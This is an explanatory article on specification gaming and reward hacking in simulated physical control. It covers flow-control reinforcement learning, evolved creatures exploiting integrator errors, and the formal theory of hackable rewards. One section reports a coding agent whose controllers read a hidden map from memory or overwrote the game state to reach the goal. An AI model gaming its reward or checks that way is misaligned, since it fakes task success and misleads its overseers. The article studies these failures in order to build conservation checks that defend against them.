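# Specification gaming in simulated physical control, and the conservation constraints used against it

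## Rewards, loopholes and conserved quantities in simulated control

Engineers can try to reduce drag on a vehicle, calm convection in a heated layer of fluid or cut a pipeline's pumping costs by acting on the flow while it runs, for instance by blowing and sucking fluid through small openings in a wall. Working out when and where to blow is hard because the equations of fluid motion are nonlinear and a flow has many degrees of freedom. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of researchers have used machine learning for this. An algorithm tries actions in a computer simulation of the flow and keeps those that raise a numerical score. Some of the resulting controllers beat hand-designed ones. Others raise the score in unintended ways, such as adding fluid, cooling the wall whose heat they were supposed to manage, or exploiting a numerical fault in the simulation. This is called specification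 gaming. One remedy, particularly well suited to physical problems, is a conservation constraint, which keeps some physical total or mean fixed whatever the controller does.

### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. *Recent advances in applying deep reinforcement learning for flow control* (Vignon, Rabault and Vinuesa, 2023) describes a loop that repeats at every time step. The agent receives an observation, which is a partial reading of the environment's current state, and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A run of these steps over a set time is an episode. At the end of the episode, the algorithm adds up the rewards as R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where the discount factor γ (usually 0.99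 or more) makes later rewards count slightly less, and adjusts the policy to raise R.

With a flow simulation as the environment, each of these words has a concrete meaning. Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies*, simulated a slow two-dimensional stream past a cylinder, which sheds vortices alternately from its two sides. The observation was the velocity at 151 points around the cylinder and in its wake. The action was the strength of two small jets on the cylinder's surface (the general term for what a controller does to the system is actuation). The policy was a neural network with slightly over 300,000 adjustable weights. The network set the jets anew every 50 steps of the flow solver, and an episode of 4,000 solver steps therefore held 80 actions. About 200 episodes, or 16,000 actions,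 sufficed for a working strategy, after roughly a day on a single processor core. The reward was

r = −C_D − 0.2 |C_L|,

where C_D is the drag coefficient (the normalised force along the stream) and C_L the lift coefficient (the force across it), both averaged over one shedding cycle.

That one number is the only information the learning algorithm receives about the goal. The designer may have a fuel bill in mind, but the bill isn't part of the training loop. The reward is a proxy for it, a measurable quantity that usually moves with the bill but doesn't have to. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (2023) uses an even simpler proxy, the percentage reduction in wall friction relative to the uncontrolled flow. Less friction is a good sign, but the jets could still consume more power than the reduction saves.

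### Specification gaming and four kinds of loophole

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reinforcement-learning reward, most authors call it reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind that draws on a collection of about 60 cases, did much to popularise the first term. In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A degenerate solution is a strategy like this, which scores well by trivialising or sidestepping the task.

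Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In simulated physics that wide reading is the useful one, since the equations, the mesh, the size of the simulated box and the length of the episode all help to decide which behaviour scores well. The loopholes then fall into four kinds:

- The reward omits a cost, such as the power that drives the jets.
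- The action changes the problem instead of solving it, as when a controller meant to calm convection removes the heating.
- The simulator has an error, and the policy draws speed or energy from it that no real system would supply.
- The training box or the scoring window flatters the policy, whose score drops in a larger domain or over a longer time.

These categories overlap. A jet that adds fluid to a stream has changed the problem, but the same case could equally be described as a reward that lacks a penalty for supplying the fluid. Some cases also involve no real trick. In *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) observe that wall controllers trained on small boxes lose much of their drag reduction on bigger flows. The policy has done what it was trained to do, and the mistake is to treat its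 small-box score as the result for bigger flows.

Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from brilliant to useless, with no objective way to tell the two ends apart. The distinction is easier to draw in flow control than in most fields, because researchers can measure whether a controller saves energy once they have written down the full energy budget.

### Conserved quantities, boundary conditions and invariants

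A conserved quantity is a physical total, such as mass, momentum or energy, that changes inside a region only through flow across the region's edge or through identifiable sources and forces. A boundary condition is what the modeller prescribes at that edge. In the cylinder simulations in *Robust active flow control over a range of Reynolds numbers* (Tang, Rabault and colleagues, 2020), fluid enters on the left with a given velocity profile, sticks to the solid walls, and leaves through an outlet on the right. The controller sets the velocity of jets on four short arcs of the cylinder. This changes a boundary condition, so it can also change the conserved totals in the fluid.

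The continuity equation for an incompressible fluid, ∇·u = 0, where u is the velocity, means that no point in the fluid creates or destroys volume. Integrating it over the whole region shows that inflow and outflow across the entire boundary balance at every instant. If the jets on a cylinder add net fluid, the same amount of extra fluid must leave through the outlet, and the solver will compute that flow without an error. Simulations of turbulence in a channel often have no outlet, because whatever leaves the box at one end re-enters at the other. In that case, the equations have no solution unless the flows through the walls add up to zero.

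Zero net mass flux means that blowing and suction cancel at every instant. Rabault and colleagues imposed it on their two jets as Q₁ + Q₂ = 0, where Q is the mass flow rate of each jet. They said that this is more realistic than adding or removing mass, makes the numerical scheme more stable, and helps ensure that drag falls because the jets control the flow and not because they provide a kind of propulsion. Only the last reason concerns specification gaming, so a constraint that closes a loophole may well have been added to keep the solver stable.

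The word "invariant" has two senses in this literature. In conservation constraints, it means a quantity that stays fixed under every allowed action, such as the net flow through the jets when Q₁ + Q₂ = 0 is enforced. Elsewhere it refers to a symmetry. In *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), many agents along a wall share a single policy, which enforces the policy's "translational invariance", meaning that if the flow pattern shifts sideways, the response shifts with it. Suárez, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues (2023) similarly write of exploiting "local invariants" in *Active flow control for three-dimensional cylinders through deep reinforcement learning*. Translation symmetry is a clearer name for this property, which is independent of conservation. For example, a policy that blows with equal strength at every point of a wall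 is symmetric but constantly injects mass.

### Where a constraint can sit

A designer can impose a constraint by penalizing violations in the reward, restricting the agent's actions, or ending the episode when a violation occurs.

The penalty term 0.2 |C_L| in the reward above is meant to discourage strategies that achieve low drag by producing a large sideways force. One unit of mean lift coefficient counts the same as 0.2 units of drag coefficient, so a manoeuvre that lowered C_D by 0.3 and raised the mean lift coefficient by 1 would still increase the reward by 0.1. Whether such a manoeuvre exists depends on the flow, and the designer has to guess the weight before knowing the answer.

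A policy cannot break a restriction on the action, however much reward it would gain by doing so. If the code forces Q₁ + Q₂ = 0 before passing the jet flow rates to the solver, no policy can inject net mass. Limits on jet strength work the same way. Rabault and colleagues kept each jet below 6% of the flow that meets the cylinder.

An ending rule stops the episode when some quantity leaves its permitted range, so the agent loses the rewards it would have collected afterwards. This deters the agent only if those rewards are positive overall. If the reward has the form −C_D, they are negative, and the agent can do better by breaking the rule early. The uncontrolled drag coefficient in this set-up is about 3.2, so 80 actions would give a total reward of roughly −256 before discounting, while breaking the rule after ten actions would give −32. Such a rule therefore needs a positive reward for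 continuing or a large penalty when it ends the episode.

### Mean subtraction with four jets

Mean subtraction, also called projection, is the usual way to impose a fixed total on many actuators. The policy outputs a raw action for each actuator, and the code subtracts the average of these actions from each one before applying the result. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*, a 2026 paper on turbulent channel flow, applies this method at every step to 256 control points on a wall to keep the net flow through the wall at zero.

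Four jets are enough to see the arithmetic. Tang and colleagues placed theirs at 75°, 105°, 255° and 285° around the cylinder, required the four flow rates to sum to zero, and limited each to 0.05 of the flow that meets the cylinder. Suppose a policy proposes the following values (invented for illustration) in those units:

| | 75° | 105° | 255° | 285° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw action | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
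| Mean, subtracted | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Applied action | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0 |

The raw action for the jet at 285° is gentle blowing, but the jet ends up sucking because the raw actions for the other jets are larger. Each jet's effect now depends on the raw actions for the others, which affects learning. Adding 0.01 to all four raw actions would change nothing in the bottom row, so the policy outputs four numbers but has only three degrees of freedom.

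Subtracting the mean can also push an action over the strength limit. Raw actions of 0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 have a mean of −0.025, so the applied values become 0.075, −0.025, −0.025 and −0.025. Cutting the first back to the limit of 0.05 leaves a sum of −0.025, which breaks the zero-sum constraint. Shrinking all four by a third satisfies both rules, with 0.05 on one jet and about −0.0167 on each of the rest. Whether the total stays fixed therefore depends on the order of operations in the code.

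Requiring the jets' flow rates to sum to zero still leaves the controller many options. The two upper jets can blow at 0.05 while the two lower ones suck at 0.05 for the whole episode, which produces a persistent force on the cylinder across the stream. Four jets at full strength with alternating signs also sum to zero, as do four idle jets, though only the full-strength jets consume power. Some propulsion also remains possible, because the constraint fixes the net mass flow and not the momentum. The jets of Tang and colleagues sit 15° to either side of the line across the stream, so they can push fluid slightly backwards or forwards. Tang and colleagues put the leftover thrust at no more than 5% of the momentum that meets the cylinder once the controlled flow has settled, and reasonably neglect it.

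### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take two reward functions and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected cumulative reward of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies in a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

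J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable; ties are permitted.

In an invented example, pushing fluid through an uncontrolled channel takes 100 units of power. Policy A lowers this to 75 but uses 30 on blowing and suction. Policy B lowers it to 85 and uses 5. Drag reduction ignores the power used for actuation, so A ranks higher, with 25% against 15% for B. Net energy saving subtracts that power, so B ranks higher, saving 10 units while A loses 5. Because the two measures rank A and B in opposite orders, they are a hackable pair on any set of policies that contains both.

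Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms strictly above a better one. The proxy becomes hackable if it counts only the attic, because it then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

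How common are unhackable pairs? For a large set of policies the answer is discouraging. Call a reward trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and call two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities in each state, does contain an open set. (The paper's abstract has a shorter version, in which one of the two rewards must be constant. That leaves out the equivalent pairs: doubling every reward gives an unhackable pair too.)

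The reason is geometric. Each policy has an expected count of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These counts are the coordinates of a point, and the policy's value is a linear function of them. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and it ranks policies by how far along that direction they lie. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies has room for a step in any direction, so it contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, because those sets also have room for such a step.

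For finite sets of policies, however, Theorem 2 states that any reward function has another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it, and unhackable with respect to it. The original statement requires only that two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this condition is too weak and that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so the theorem fails for every set of just two policies. With only policies A and B, a second reward must rank them as the first does, reverse them or tie them. With three policies whose visit counts do not lie on one line, a suitable second reward can exist. If their true values are 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that assigns them 1, 1 and 2 ties the first two but reverses no ranking.

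These results do not by themselves justify restricting what a controller may do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation. A zero-sum rule on jets limits the set of policies but does not make it finite. Removing some actions from a finite environment leaves a smaller environment with its own stochastic policies, and Theorem 1 still applies as long as every state is reachable and at least two actions remain. If the set of policies is finite, Theorem 2 guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that drag reduction is such a proxy.

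A constraint can also help by changing how the two rewards compare on the remaining policies. Suppose the true outcome equals the proxy minus a penalty that depends only on the net mass injected. Under zero net mass flux, that penalty is zero for every allowed policy, so the proxy and outcome rank the policies identically and the loophole is completely closed. Now add a second penalty for the power used at the wall, which the constraint does not fix. Unless this penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, the two rewards are no longer equivalent and, by Theorem 1, the allowed policies must include an inverted pair.

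This reasoning is a guide rather than a proof for real flow controllers, because the theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Fluid velocities and jet strengths vary continuously, and a reward averaged over the past shedding cycle depends on earlier steps.

A hackable reward also may not be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts inversions that no learning algorithm would reach. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues give a milder definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference does. If the reference is "no control" and A is the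 policy with the highest drag reduction, A counts as hacking because it wastes 5 units. Had its actuation used 20 units instead of 30, A would have saved 5 units and would not count as hacking, since it would still be worse than B but better than leaving the flow alone. An engineer deciding whether to install the jets will probably care more about this milder definition.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a parallel theory for errors in the simulator. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which describe how the system responds to an action. The pair of models is exploitable if some two policies rank in opposite orders under them. On any policy set that contains an open set, every non-trivial and non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable, so the problem applies to any imperfect simulator. Its severity depends on the size of the error and how far ahead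 the agent looks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 100. If the transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01, the paper's formula allows the two models to disagree about a pair of policies by almost 50 in each direction. Some models attain this worst case. In two small exploitable examples with a maximum total of 10, the actual disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

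## Controllers that exploit errors in the simulator, from 1994

Karl Sims's computer-graphics project *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) produced an early and often retold case of controllers that drew energy from faulty physics code. Its creatures, made of jointed blocks, swam, jumped and followed a light in a simulated world. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to produce both the bodies and the small neural networks that drove their joints, rather than designing them himself. The algorithm tests a population of candidates, copies the best scorers with random changes, and repeats. The score, called fitness, serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning. Sims typically tested 300 creatures at a time, kept the top fifth, and ran 50 to 100 generations. For swimming, the score was the creature's average speed in a trial of about ten simulated seconds.

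Some of the early swimmers were far too fast because they exploited numerical errors in Sims's simulator, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The paper collects 32 anecdotes from the researchers involved, and Sims is a co-author. His simulator first used the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to step an equation through time. This worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when parts moved quickly, and creatures that twitched small body parts gained free energy from those errors. Jumpers exploited a separate fault in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when two corners of its own body touched in a certain way.

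Sims repaired the code, and the simulator he published used a much more accurate fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that adapts the time step to the estimated error. It also shortened any step that would have let bodies sink too far into each other. He warned that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors.

Other creatures scored well without exploiting a bug. Walkers evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because a fall turns height into speed. They would have passed an energy check, since the physics was correct. Sims dealt with this by letting each body go limp on a frictionless floor until its centre of mass stopped sinking before starting the trial.

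### How a time step creates energy

A mass on a spring shows where the swimmers' free energy came from. Let x be the displacement, v the velocity and ω the natural frequency in radians per second. The exact motion keeps the energy per unit mass, E = ½(v² + ω²x²), constant. The explicit Euler method computes both new values from the old ones:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + Δt vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − ω²Δt xₙ.

Substituting these into the energy makes the two cross terms, +ω²Δt xₙvₙ and −ω²Δt xₙvₙ, cancel. What remains is

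Eₙ₊₁ = [1 + (ωΔt)²] Eₙ.

The extra term is never negative, so the error can't average out. The exact motion follows a circle in the plane with axes ωx and v. An Euler step follows the tangent, so it always lands slightly outside the circle.

With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 100 steps, or one simulated second, the spring holds 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times the energy it started with, though nothing has pushed it. Over a ten-second trial the factor would be about 21,000. The gain depends strongly on frequency:

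| ω | Δt (s) | Energy factor per step | Energy factor after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.0025 | 1.65 |

A slow stroke gains about 1% in a second, while a fast twitch gains far more. Selection for speed therefore favours twitching, even if no creature in the first generation does it well. Water resistance doesn't necessarily remove the advantage. If drag proportional to velocity drains the oscillation's energy at rate c per second, the Euler solution still grows whenever c is less than ω²Δt, which is 1 per second in the main example. Halving the time step halves this threshold and weakens the exploit, but some free energy remains.

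A small change in the order of the calculation removes the drift. The semi-implicit Euler method updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − ω²Δt xₙ

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + Δt vₙ₊₁.

This method is symplectic, which for one spring means that it preserves areas in the plane of position and velocity. It doesn't conserve E exactly. It does conserve a slightly different quantity, ½(v² + ω²x² − ω²Δt xv), as substitution confirms. For ωΔt = 0.1 that quantity never differs from E by more than 5% of E. The computed energy therefore wobbles within a band of about 11% from lowest to highest, however long the simulation runs, and the spring can't accumulate a surplus. (The argument ignores rounding errors and needs ωΔt below 2.)

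That guarantee covers a passive spring with a fixed time step, but a creature has muscles that add energy, drag that removes it and collisions that change velocities abruptly. The simulator's designer can add a check at each step that the change in the body's energy equals the work done by the muscles and other outside forces, minus the losses. In the spring example the outside work is zero, so the 1% energy gain at the first step fails the check. The code can then end the trial, repeat the step with a smaller Δt, or scale the motion back to the permitted energy.

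A rule that allows an unexplained energy gain of 0.1% per step lets the energy grow by a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 steps, so the check has to add up the discrepancies over the whole trial. Scaling the motion back corrects only the energy. The Euler spring would still oscillate about 0.3% too slowly, because its timing error does not depend on how much energy it holds.

For Sims's jumpers, a momentum check would be the more direct test. Forces between two parts of the same body come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cannot accelerate its centre of mass. If the body's total momentum still changes after the code subtracts the effects of gravity and the push of the ground, the collision routine is at fault. An energy budget would also flag the leap, because the creature gained height without its muscles supplying the energy.

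Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a cruder safeguard. Around 1999, they rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements so violent that the engine could no longer solve for the forces at the joints, and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature, stopped the trial when the count passed a threshold, and checked for implausibly high velocities. This method catches such sudden failures but could miss errors that build up slowly without triggering a warning. They thought that any engine then available would need such checks, because evolutionary search almost inevitably runs into an engine's weaknesses.

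### Vibrating robots and an aircraft brake

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney's simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the collision code detected the contact and pushed them out again. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

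An energy check would have caught this. In a simple model where the ground acts as a spring of stiffness k, a cell that arrives at speed v can be as far as vΔt below the surface when the code first detects it, where Δt is the time step. The spring then holds up to ½k(vΔt)² of energy that no muscle or fall supplied, and doubling the time step quadruples this amount. The check would have to include the energy stored in the contact. A momentum check on the robot alone would be ambiguous, because real ground also pushes upwards.

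In the third case, from software engineering, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to stop aircraft on a runway, described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and every 10 metres the program sets the pressure on the drums' brakes. A simulator penalised each program for running past 335 metres, loading the cable above 360 kilonewtons, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, and exceeding the aircraft's structural limit at the hook, so a perfect program would score zero.

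Feldt expected a long search, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store. The number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. It treated this as no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so braking that would have destroyed a real aircraft received an excellent score.

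A conservation check would have caught this error if it had used the same force that entered the score. The most energetic aircraft in Feldt's specification carries 8.81 × 10⁷ joules. Stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, because force times distance must equal the energy removed. A logged stop with no force is therefore inconsistent with conservation of energy. A check that only confirmed that the aircraft's kinetic energy fell to zero would have missed the error. A test for numerical overflow would have been simpler than either check.

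The 80 programs whose results Feldt published failed an average of 13% of 10,000 test cases, so they were not perfect. But Feldt does call it crucial that the evaluation environment contain no errors, because every evolved program depends on that environment.

### Exploits in learned and machine-written code

Reinforcement learning produced similar behaviour in newer engines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the hide-and-seek experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2020, in which two teams of agents could move boxes and ramps in the physics engine MuJoCo. The seekers "surfed" on boxes to get around the hiders' forts, and new exploits kept appearing after the developers had fixed earlier ones. A momentum check would flag the surfing if the force that moved the box and its rider had no equal and opposite force on the floor, but it would not detect an exploit that obeys the engine's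 force balance.

Since 2025, researchers have reported related problems with language models that write controllers or designs as code. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a design task rather than a control task, a language model proposed shapes for solar collectors and a simulator scored them. The first runs produced extremely high scores from structures whose upper tiers floated unsupported, and from shapes that exploited the coarse way the simulator traced light. Requiring forces to balance would rule out the floating tiers. An energy budget would catch the optical exploit only if the simulated collector absorbed more light than reached it, so a shape could still overstate its output if it stayed below that limit.

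To fix this, the team had a coding agent work with a human expert after each search to check the best designs for physical violations, then rewrite either the scoring function or the simulator before the next search. This speeds up repairs, but a person or program still has to recognise each violation.

A coding agent can also bypass the physics. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) describes an agent that had to write controllers for small grid worlds, where a legitimate controller receives only part of the map and acts only through its moves. On hard tasks, some of the controllers it wrote read the complete map from the running program's memory or changed the stored state so that the player jumped straight to the goal. The researchers responded with clearer instructions and a filter that rejected code using certain software packages.

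A grid world has no mass or energy to conserve, so the nearest equivalent is a rule that the player moves at most one square per step. That rule would expose the jump to the goal, but not a controller that read the hidden map and then walked to the goal one legal step at a time. Blocking the controller's access to the map requires separating its code from the simulator's memory.

### Bug reports or invalid results

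Lehman and colleagues classify the physics exploits as "unintended debugging", because each one points to a fault that would otherwise remain in the simulator. They credit Feldt's experience with helping to start a branch of software engineering that uses evolutionary search to find bugs. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, applied the idea to requirements. He tested 400 evolved brake controllers and used their failures to examine whether the specification made sense. Because no program ever broke the limit on cable force, for example, he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough.

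A simulator that recorded excessive forces as zero would also have shown no cable breaks, and following the suggestion to fit a weaker cable could then have been disastrous. The absence of violations is therefore evidence about the cable only if the force calculation is right. Nothing indicates that the zero-force error affected the 1999 results.

Sims himself called debugging by evolution lazy, often amusing and not necessarily practical. Lehman and colleagues describe a case that supports him, in which William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model, the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Each exploit identified a real fault, but the physicists could not tell from the number of faults found how many remained.

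The case for treating results as invalid is strongest when a controller has to work outside the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a language model wrote the reward for a four-legged robot. A reward tuned only in simulation, without randomised physics or a safety instruction, produced a controller that moved the real robot at 0.0 metres per second. The failure may not have come from a bug, since ordinary differences between simulation and hardware can have the same effect, but either way the simulated score was of no use to someone who wanted a walking robot.

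Simulator errors can also lower scores. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports robot benchmarks in which the controller places an object correctly, the contact solver then ejects it, and the benchmark records a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations fail the same way. The researchers traced the fault to a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, a widely used physics engine, and the ejections disappeared when they reduced the threshold. Discarding only suspiciously good results would not remove errors of this kind.

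The two views are compatible because an exploit can be good evidence about the simulator without being evidence that the controller can do its task. After fixing the simulator, the designer has to train and score the controllers again, including those that looked normal, because a small advantage from a numerical error is much harder to spot than a creature that leaps like a grasshopper.

Conservation checks help to find simulator errors but have limits. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) looks for faults by recovering conserved quantities, such as energy, from a simulator's behaviour. In one test environment, the standard time step of 0.2 was too coarse for the method to recover the energy directly. The faulty versions of that environment had different energy formulas, which gave values between 21.07 and 63.70 for an upright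 pose whose correct energy is 19.60. A simulator with wrong constants can conserve its incorrect energy perfectly, so a check for drift would miss the error, and only comparison with the correct formula would reveal it.

Another test is to alter the numerics and check whether the result changes. The monitoring tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* replays a recorded episode exactly, then reruns it with one solver setting changed. In the spring example, halving the time step reduces the energy after one second from 2.7 to 1.65 times its initial value. Real springs have no time step, so this difference alone shows that the extra energy is an artefact.

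## Pumping mistaken for drag reduction, and the energy bound of 2009

A controller can score well in a simulation with entirely correct physics if the score omits the energy the controller uses. Researchers in fluid mechanics argued over such a case in the 2000s, in which the controls were simple rules written by hand.

The setting was channel flow, in which a pressure gradient pushes fluid between two long parallel walls. A slow flow is laminar, meaning its layers slide smoothly over one another, and its speed rises along a parabola from zero at the walls to a maximum halfway between them. A faster flow becomes turbulent, and its eddies sweep fast fluid towards the walls, which increases friction. Hasegawa, Quadrio and Frohnapfel (2014) simulated a small turbulent channel in *Numerical simulation of turbulent duct flows with constant power input*, and their Reynolds numbers imply that the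 flow needed about 4.2 times the power of a laminar flow at the same flow rate.

### Opposition control

Choi, Moin and Kim introduced the standard hand-designed method, opposition control, in 1994. Much of the friction in a turbulent channel comes from vortices that lie along the flow near the wall, pushing fluid down on one side and lifting it on the other. Opposition control senses the vertical velocity on a plane just above the wall and applies the opposite velocity at the wall beneath:

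v_w(x, z, t) = −v(x, y_d, z, t).

Here x runs along the channel, z across it and y away from the wall. The height of the sensing plane, y_d, is typically about 8% of the distance from the wall to the centreline in recent simulations. The wall blows where a vortex pushes fluid down and sucks where it lifts fluid up, which weakens the vortices. In a periodic channel, as much fluid crosses the sensing plane upwards as downwards, so the rule satisfies zero net mass flux without needing to subtract the mean.

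Opposition control also uses little energy. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*, it reduced friction by 23.05% and used 0.15% of the uncontrolled driving power at the wall, whereas a policy trained only to reduce friction used 5.90%. Cavallazzi and colleagues measured a similar drag reduction of 22.5%. The method also works on less idealised shapes. Wang, Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-guided surrogate learning enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings*, combined it with weak uniform suction on a simulated wing and reduced total drag by 8.9%, a net saving of 8.8% after accounting for the energy used in actuation.

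### Drag below the laminar level

In *Sublaminar skin-friction drag in controlled channel flow*, Kang, Min and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that a wave of blowing and suction travelling upstream kept drag below the laminar value at the same mass flux. Because turbulence raises friction, that value looks like a natural lower limit. A wave travelling downstream raised drag. The full paper, by Min, Kang, Speyer and Kim, followed in 2006.

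The wave needs no sensors. If lengths are in half-heights of the channel and velocities in units of the centreline velocity, the velocity into the fluid at both walls is

v_w = a cos[k(x − ct)],

with k = 0.5 and c = −2, where the minus sign means upstream. Speyer and Kim (2009), in *Periodic Control of Turbulent Boundary Layers*, a report to the US Air Force, give the results for an initially turbulent channel. An amplitude a of 0.1 reduced drag by 30%, and an amplitude of 0.25 reduced it by 70%. By a standard empirical friction law, laminar flow in this channel would have somewhere around 40% of the turbulent drag, so the stronger wave, with 30% left, was below the laminar level.

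An identity that Fukagata, Iwamoto and Kasagi derived in 2002 explains how this is possible. For a channel with a fixed flow rate,

C_f = 6/Re_b + 3 ∫₀² (1 − y) ⟨−u′v′⟩ dy,

where C_f is the normalised friction, Re_b the Reynolds number based on the mean velocity, and u′ and v′ the fluctuations in velocity along the channel and away from the lower wall. The term 6/Re_b is the laminar friction. The integral is normally positive, because fluid moving towards a wall tends to be faster than its surroundings. The upstream wave shifts the timing of u′ relative to v′ so that the integral becomes negative, and the total friction drops below 6/Re_b.

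The wave satisfies the usual conservation constraints. A cosine averages to zero over whole wavelengths, so the walls add no net mass, and the simulation holds the mean flow rate fixed. Neither constraint prevents large local exchanges of fluid. By continuity, a wave with a = 0.25 makes the flow rate through a given cross-section vary by ±1 around its mean, which is about 1.33 in these units for a laminar channel.

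Some of the low-drag results also depended on the starting state. In Speyer and Kim's simulations, the wave with amplitude 0.1 kept drag below the laminar level when the flow started perfectly laminar, but led to turbulence and higher drag when they added a small disturbance at the start. The wave made the flow unstable, but without the added disturbance, the simulation contained almost nothing for the instability to amplify.

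Hoepffner and Fukagata (2009) objected to calling the effect drag reduction. They compared the blowing-and-suction wave with peristalsis, in which a wave of wall deformation squeezes fluid along a tube, as in the gut. Both produced a net flow in a channel with no imposed pressure gradient, so both could be called pumping. Opposition control would do nothing in the same test, because still fluid has no velocity to oppose.

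The disagreement was partly about words, since Speyer and Kim also describe the wave as inducing a mass flux opposite to its direction of travel. But the choice of word affects how to interpret the score, because if the walls do some of the pumping, the pressure gradient can fall without any reduction in the work needed to move the fluid.

### The energy budget

Whether the wave saves power is a question for an energy budget, which follows from the equation of motion. Floryan (2022), in *A fundamental limit on energy savings in controlled channel flow*, gives the derivation in a general form. For stationary walls and a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ, the equation is

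ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + G e_x,

where G is the driving pressure gradient, e_x the unit vector along the channel, and p the remaining pressure. Taking the dot product of each term with the velocity u turns forces into powers, and integrating over the box adds them up. The contributions from the open ends cancel because the flow is periodic. Over a long time, the kinetic energy neither grows nor shrinks on average, which leaves

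P_pump + P_wall = D.

All three terms are time averages:

- Pumping power is P_pump = G U_b V, where U_b is the mean velocity along the channel and V the volume of the box.
- Wall power is P_wall = ∫(p + ½ρv_w²) v_w dA over both walls, where v_w is positive for blowing. It is the power needed to push fluid in against the wall pressure, plus the kinetic energy that this fluid carries.
- Dissipation is D = μ∫|∇u|² dV, the rate at which viscosity turns motion into heat.

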